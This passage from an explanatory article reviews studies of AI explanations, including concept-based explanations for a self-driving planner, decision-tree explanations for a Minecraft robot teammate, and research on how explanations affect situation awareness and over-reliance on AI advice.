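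The planner had learned what human driving looks like from 80 hours of expert driving. CW-Net leaves the first three steps alone and splits the fourth in two. A *concept classifier* C turns each list of numbers into eight or ten scores, one for each concept. A new reward layer R′ then calculates the reward from those scores alone. If E(h, τ) is the list of numbers for path τ in scene h, the car follows the path with the highest value of

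R′(C(E(h, τ)))

The researchers trained the two new parts together, giving equal weight to two aims. The classifier had to match labels on the training scenes, and the reward layer had to choose the same path as the original planner. In simulation, the car's driving scores changed by less than 1%.

A toy version shows how a concept can become a reason. Suppose there are only two paths and two concepts. STOP is +1 for the path where the car stops and −1 for the path where it drives on. ASV ("approaching stopped vehicle") is +1 if the classifier detects such a vehicle and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is STOP × ASV.

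| ASV | Reward for stopping | Reward for driving on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | Stop |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Drive on |

Changing ASV and rerunning the planner changes the choice, so ASV is a cause by the earlier test. CW-Net's real reward layer is a small neural network, which makes the role of each concept harder to determine.

### Three surprises on a test track

The researchers drove a car with CW-Net on a private track. A safety driver sat at the wheel, with a screen that showed the concepts as percentages. The surprising events were unplanned. When one occurred, the researchers recorded what the driver thought the reason was, before and after the driver looked at the concepts.

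In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause. The screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", which covers anything within three metres, and there were cars parked beside the road. The driver took over, moved further from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car drove off.

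In the second case, the car braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the value of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen just before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone, and the car braked again in the same place, with a similar pattern of speed and concept values. The planner had apparently mistaken the empty road for one with a stopped vehicle. The correct level 2 explanation can therefore be that the system misperceived something, as with the self-driving car that misread a speed sign.

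The third case involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the screen showed "close to cyclist" below 1% throughout. Without the screen, someone might have concluded that the planner could handle cyclists. The driver, who could choose the speed at which to hand over control, noticed the low figure and gradually began to hand over at lower speeds.

A later analysis showed that the driver was right to be careful. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system braked because a collision was imminent.

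CW-Net did not explain why the car stopped, because the cause was outside the planner. The low percentage was useful as a warning that the usual explanation might be wrong. It could also have been a false alarm, since the percentage would also be low if the planner used information about cyclists but the classifier failed to detect it. The later analysis was needed to distinguish these two possibilities.

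### Tests with more people

One driver's change of mind is weak evidence, so Kenny and colleagues showed replays of the three cases to nine drivers and engineers from Motional and to 30 members of the public. The participants judged two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, said how confident they were, and predicted what the car would do if something were different. They then watched the replay with the concepts displayed and answered again.

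Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 lay people improved, meaning that they switched to the correct reason, became more confident in it, or became less confident in the wrong one. In both groups, people whose choice of reason improved also tended to make better predictions. This is encouraging because the prediction is harder to copy from the screen. But everyone saw the replay twice and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing it a second time.

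A larger online SAGAT study had a comparison group and used clips from the car's drives on public roads in Las Vegas. The researchers recruited 100 people and kept 99 after an attention check. Of these, 51 saw the concepts, and 48 saw the car's speed and steering instead, so that both groups had something to read. After each clip, the screen went black and the participants answered six two-option questions, four about perception, one about comprehension and one about projection.

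Six of the clips showed surprising behaviour, such as braking for no visible reason, and six showed ordinary driving. The table gives the difference between the groups as Cohen's *d*, the gap between their average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. A positive number means the group with the concepts did better.

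| Level | Surprising clips | Ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| 2, comprehension | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| 3, projection | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three effects in the surprising clips were statistically significant. None of the effects in the ordinary clips were significant after a correction for the number of tests, and Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no harm in those clips.

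That conclusion is too strong for level 2. A drop of 0.51 is a medium-sized effect, and with groups of 51 and 48 it gives a p-value of about 0.01 before the correction. People may have understood ordinary driving less well with the concepts on the screen, perhaps because they looked for a special reason when there was none. A larger study could settle this, which matters because most driving is ordinary.

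The gain at level 2 may also overstate understanding, because participants who saw "approaching stopped vehicle" light up could choose the matching answer without thinking about the car. The smaller gain at level 3 is better evidence of understanding, since the screen did not display the answer.

A more serious limitation is that the concepts on the screen did not cause what the car did in the Las Vegas clips. For safety reasons, a human drove the car while CW-Net ran in the background, and the researchers picked moments when the human's driving happened to resemble the planner's behaviour on the track. The study shows that people can understand and use this kind of explanation, but it can't show that the explanations were true of the decisions people saw.

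### Are the concepts the real reasons?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the reward layer receives only the concept scores. If so, CW-Net avoids the main objection to surrogates and attributions, which is that they may describe a process the model does not use.

The claim doesn't apply to one of the three track cases, the one with the parked cars. There, the researchers used an alternative design that runs the classifier alongside the original reward layer. The planner never uses the classifier's scores, and the researchers acknowledge that this version may be less faithful. The evidence that the parked cars mattered comes from moving the car, which also changed everything else about its position.

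The first concern with the main design is its classifier's accuracy. On scenes not used in training, the classifier had an average *precision* of 23%, so most of the concepts it reported were absent. Its *recall* was 77%, so it detected most of the concepts that were present. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.31, but it was 0.82 for slow driving and close to zero for cyclists.

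The researchers reply that an inaccurate concept can be particularly useful, because it may reveal that the planner itself confuses two kinds of scene. The phantom vehicle supports their view, since the driver learned something true about the planner from the classifier's mistake about the road.

However, this defence depends on what the score means. The planner uses the score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" by design, but that doesn't mean it "thinks" there is a stopped vehicle. The score is so often high without one that it may be responding to something else, such as a shadow or the shape of a kerb. The cone test ruled out the cone but did not identify what the score was responding to.

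The second worry is that concept scores can carry hidden information, a known problem with this type of model that researchers call *leakage*. The reward layer receives a number with many decimal places for each concept, rather than a yes or no. Suppose "approaching stopped vehicle" scores 1.02 at one junction and 1.03 at another. The driver sees practically the same percentage both times, but the reward layer could have learned in training to associate the slightly higher score with, for example, a bend in the road. The car would then behave differently for a reason the screen doesn't show.

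Some leakage seems likely in CW-Net. With only eight or ten yes/no answers, many of the 146 paths would get identical rewards, and the planner could hardly choose between them as well as the original did. The decimals therefore probably hold details about the paths that the concept names don't cover.

The screen also shows scores only for the path the car chose. A driver who asks why the car stopped instead of driving on needs to know how the two paths differed. If "approaching stopped vehicle" scored the same for both paths, it might still matter in combination with another concept, as in the toy example, but the screen alone wouldn't show how.

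To test for these problems, developers could round the scores to yes or no and see whether the planner still chooses the same paths. They could also lower one score, leave the rest alone, and see whether the car drives on. Until someone runs these tests on the case in question, "The car stopped because the score for a stopped vehicle rose" is a well-supported hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, which is more than most explanations of neural networks have.

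### A robot teammate that shows its reasons

Paleja and colleagues avoided doubts about whether the explanation was faithful by writing the robot's policy themselves. In their Minecraft task, a person builds a house while a robot gathers wood and stone and makes tools. The robot uses two small decision trees, one to guess what the person is doing and one to choose its own action. The researchers can therefore display the whole policy as an explanation that is certain to be accurate.

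In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of the game under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase with the result of each tree (such as "Human is building"), and the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted. They took a SAGAT test every two minutes.

Neither explanation helped at level 1, because people could already see what the robot was doing. At level 2, the phrase helped and the trees helped more. Only the trees improved projection. It makes sense that people need to know more of the policy to predict what the robot will do than to understand why it did something, and Sanneman and Shah expected this when they separated the two levels.

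In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot against the clock. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but some were much faster than others in a test beforehand. The researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the trees did not make them faster. Experts took longer when they had explanations. They were also slower when the display showed both of the robot's trees than when it showed only the one for its own actions. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved roughly as experts expected, so reading the explanations took more time than it saved.

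The difference between experts and novices needs to be replicated, because the groups were small and the researchers divided participants into them only after looking at the data. But it fits the results from Las Vegas, where the concepts helped with surprising events but not with ordinary events. An explanation seems to be worth reading when it corrects the reader's understanding, and an expert watching a predictable robot has little to correct.

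In the questionnaires, however, both experts and novices rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent than the robot without explanations and felt closer to it, so a designer who relied on these ratings would have given everyone the trees. The standard workload questionnaire showed no differences between the conditions, even though explanations had slowed the experts down.

### Explanations in driving and in rescue work

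Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, tested Sanneman and Shah's levels more directly by adding one at a time. They recruited 340 people online and divided them among seven conditions. Each person watched six short simulated drives in which the car did something unexpected. In one drive, the car stops abruptly, and a pedestrian then crosses from behind a bus. The explanations for it were:

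- **Level 1:** "Running pedestrian detected"
- **Level 2:** the same, plus the pedestrian's intention to cross the street
- **Level 3:** all of this, plus a 90% risk of hitting the pedestrian

Some participants read the explanations, some also heard them, and a comparison group got none. SAGAT scores were clearly higher with an explanation than without, and slightly higher when participants also heard it. But scores did not differ significantly between the three levels of explanation. Once people knew there was a pedestrian, they could perhaps work out the rest, as any driver would. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that participants predicted the danger from the level 2 message. They also point out that the clips lasted under a minute and that participants had no other task.

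Their test may also have missed what a level 2 explanation adds. In the sample comprehension question, participants had to say what had caught their attention, with options including the pedestrian's intention to cross and heavy traffic ahead. This tests whether people understood what was happening on the road rather than why the car was doing something, which Kenny and colleagues asked about.

People trusted the car most with the level 2 explanation. They also reported a higher workload with it than with the level 1 explanation or none. The researchers think that these participants may have been working harder to interpret the scene. If so, some extra effort could be a sign that an explanation is working, and a designer shouldn't try to reduce workload to zero.

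According to Avetisyan and colleagues, Koo and colleagues ran an experiment in 2015 in which a car braked by itself to avoid an obstacle, after telling the driver what it was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. Drivers who got both messages drove most safely but had the highest workload. Those who got only level 1 information, about what the car was doing, drove worse because they tried to take back control without understanding why the car had acted.

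In Zhang's study, 34 participants supervised simulated rescue robots. They decided which characteristics of victims should count most, and the robots chose whom to rescue on that basis. The robots explained to half of the participants which characteristic had determined their choice (level 2) and whom they would have rescued if the participant had set different priorities (level 3).

The explanations raised the average SAGAT score from 30 to 41 out of 100, and the score for projection from 26 to 40. Comprehension did not improve significantly, but the test had only two questions at that level, so it could easily have missed an effect. Asked to compare the explanation's two parts, 82% of participants thought the counterfactual part was better for understanding causes. This fits the close link between causes and counterfactuals that makes level 2 hard to separate from level 3.

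Explanations did not make people feel more in control of the robots, although Zhang had hoped they would also have this effect. Average ratings of control were about 3.1 out of 5 in both groups.

### Where the experiments disagree

The four SAGAT experiments found improvements at different levels.

| Experiment | People | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny and colleagues, surprising clips | 99 | Better | Better | Better |
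| Paleja and colleagues, short phrase | 48 | No change | Better | No change |
| Paleja and colleagues, decision trees | 48 | No change | Better | Better |
| Zhang | 34 | No change | No change | Better |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | 340 | Better overall | Better overall | Better overall |

(The last experiment reported only a total score for the three levels.)

Differences in what people could already see explain much of the disagreement. People who watched the Minecraft game could see the robot's screen, so an explanation had nothing to add at level 1. Viewers in the Las Vegas study could not see what the planner was responding to, and their largest gain was at level 1. All four experiments found that explanations improved awareness in some way, which is reasonable support for Sanneman and Shah's idea that explanations can supply awareness.

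The evidence on performance is more mixed. In the simulator experiments that Chen, Barnes and colleagues reviewed, operators did better as their agents became more transparent, but the Minecraft experts did worse. The online driving studies didn't measure driving, so it is unknown whether Kenny and colleagues' participants would have reacted faster or more safely behind the wheel.

### Following advice that is wrong

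Many people who receive explanations are deciding whether to follow a system's recommendation, such as a diagnosis or a credit score. *Over-reliance* means following a recommendation when it is wrong, and an explanation should help people avoid it.

Explaining a prediction often does not help people make better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow an AI system's predictions more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues similarly found that explanations based on features or rules often add no benefit beyond that of the prediction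 itself.

People can rely more on a program without making better decisions. Suppose a program gives the lender's loan officers the right recommendation for 80 of 100 applicants and the wrong one for 20, and an officer can approve or reject each applicant.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 68 |
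| With explanations | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 |

The explanations lead the officer to accept four more good recommendations and four more bad ones, so the lender's results stay the same even though the officer feels better informed.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not. They would have scored higher by accepting every AI answer, since the AI was right about 76% of the time.

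A November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a more favourable result. Explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable loss in their ability to overrule wrong advice. But the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. They may have made people somewhat more willing to agree.

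These results are less surprising given that a level 2 explanation shows the loan officer why the program recommended rejection, but not whether the applicant would repay. The reason helps only if the officer knows something that the program doesn't, such as the bank error in the earlier example. Otherwise, the officer can judge only whether the reason sounds sensible, which it can even when the recommendation is wrong.

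*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier work in which causal explanations helped people notice that an AI system was unreliable, and other work in which non-experts were more likely to over-rely on AI because they were less able to judge its answers. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their logic. The paper explores whether showing explanations only when a person's trust is low would work better.

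Feeling that one understands also differed from actually understanding in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025). Interfaces that let people explore explanations increased their trust and sense of understanding, which partly explained why they over-relied on the system more. But participants who scored higher on an objective test of their understanding of the features also made better decisions with the system. This is a correlation, and more capable people may do better at both. Still, it suggests that the lender should test its loan officers' understanding before assuming that explanations will improve their decisions.

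In medicine, few researchers have carried out such tests. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies and found little work on whether the explanations were faithful, whether clinicians trusted them, or whether they were usable in practice. (The article calls itself a meta-analysis, but the studies were too different for it to combine their effects.)

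### Noticing a false explanation

People are good at rejecting a false explanation when they can see for themselves that it is false. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* asked a model that handles both images and text why a car was doing something it was not doing, such as turning right when it was driving straight. The model failed to correct the question and gave a wrong answer. Twenty people each judged five of these answers, and they correctly identified the answer as wrong in 97 of the 100 judgments. They were less sure about the answers to ordinary questions, accepting 78 out of 100.

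These participants could compare each answer with a picture of the road, but a customer has nothing to compare a credit explanation with. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a lender whose explanation cites "employment stability" although its model doesn't use it. They warn that such explanations create an illusion of accountability while the true reasons escape scrutiny. An applicant could understand this explanation perfectly and still spend the next year in a job they dislike to improve a score that doesn't depend on employment stability.
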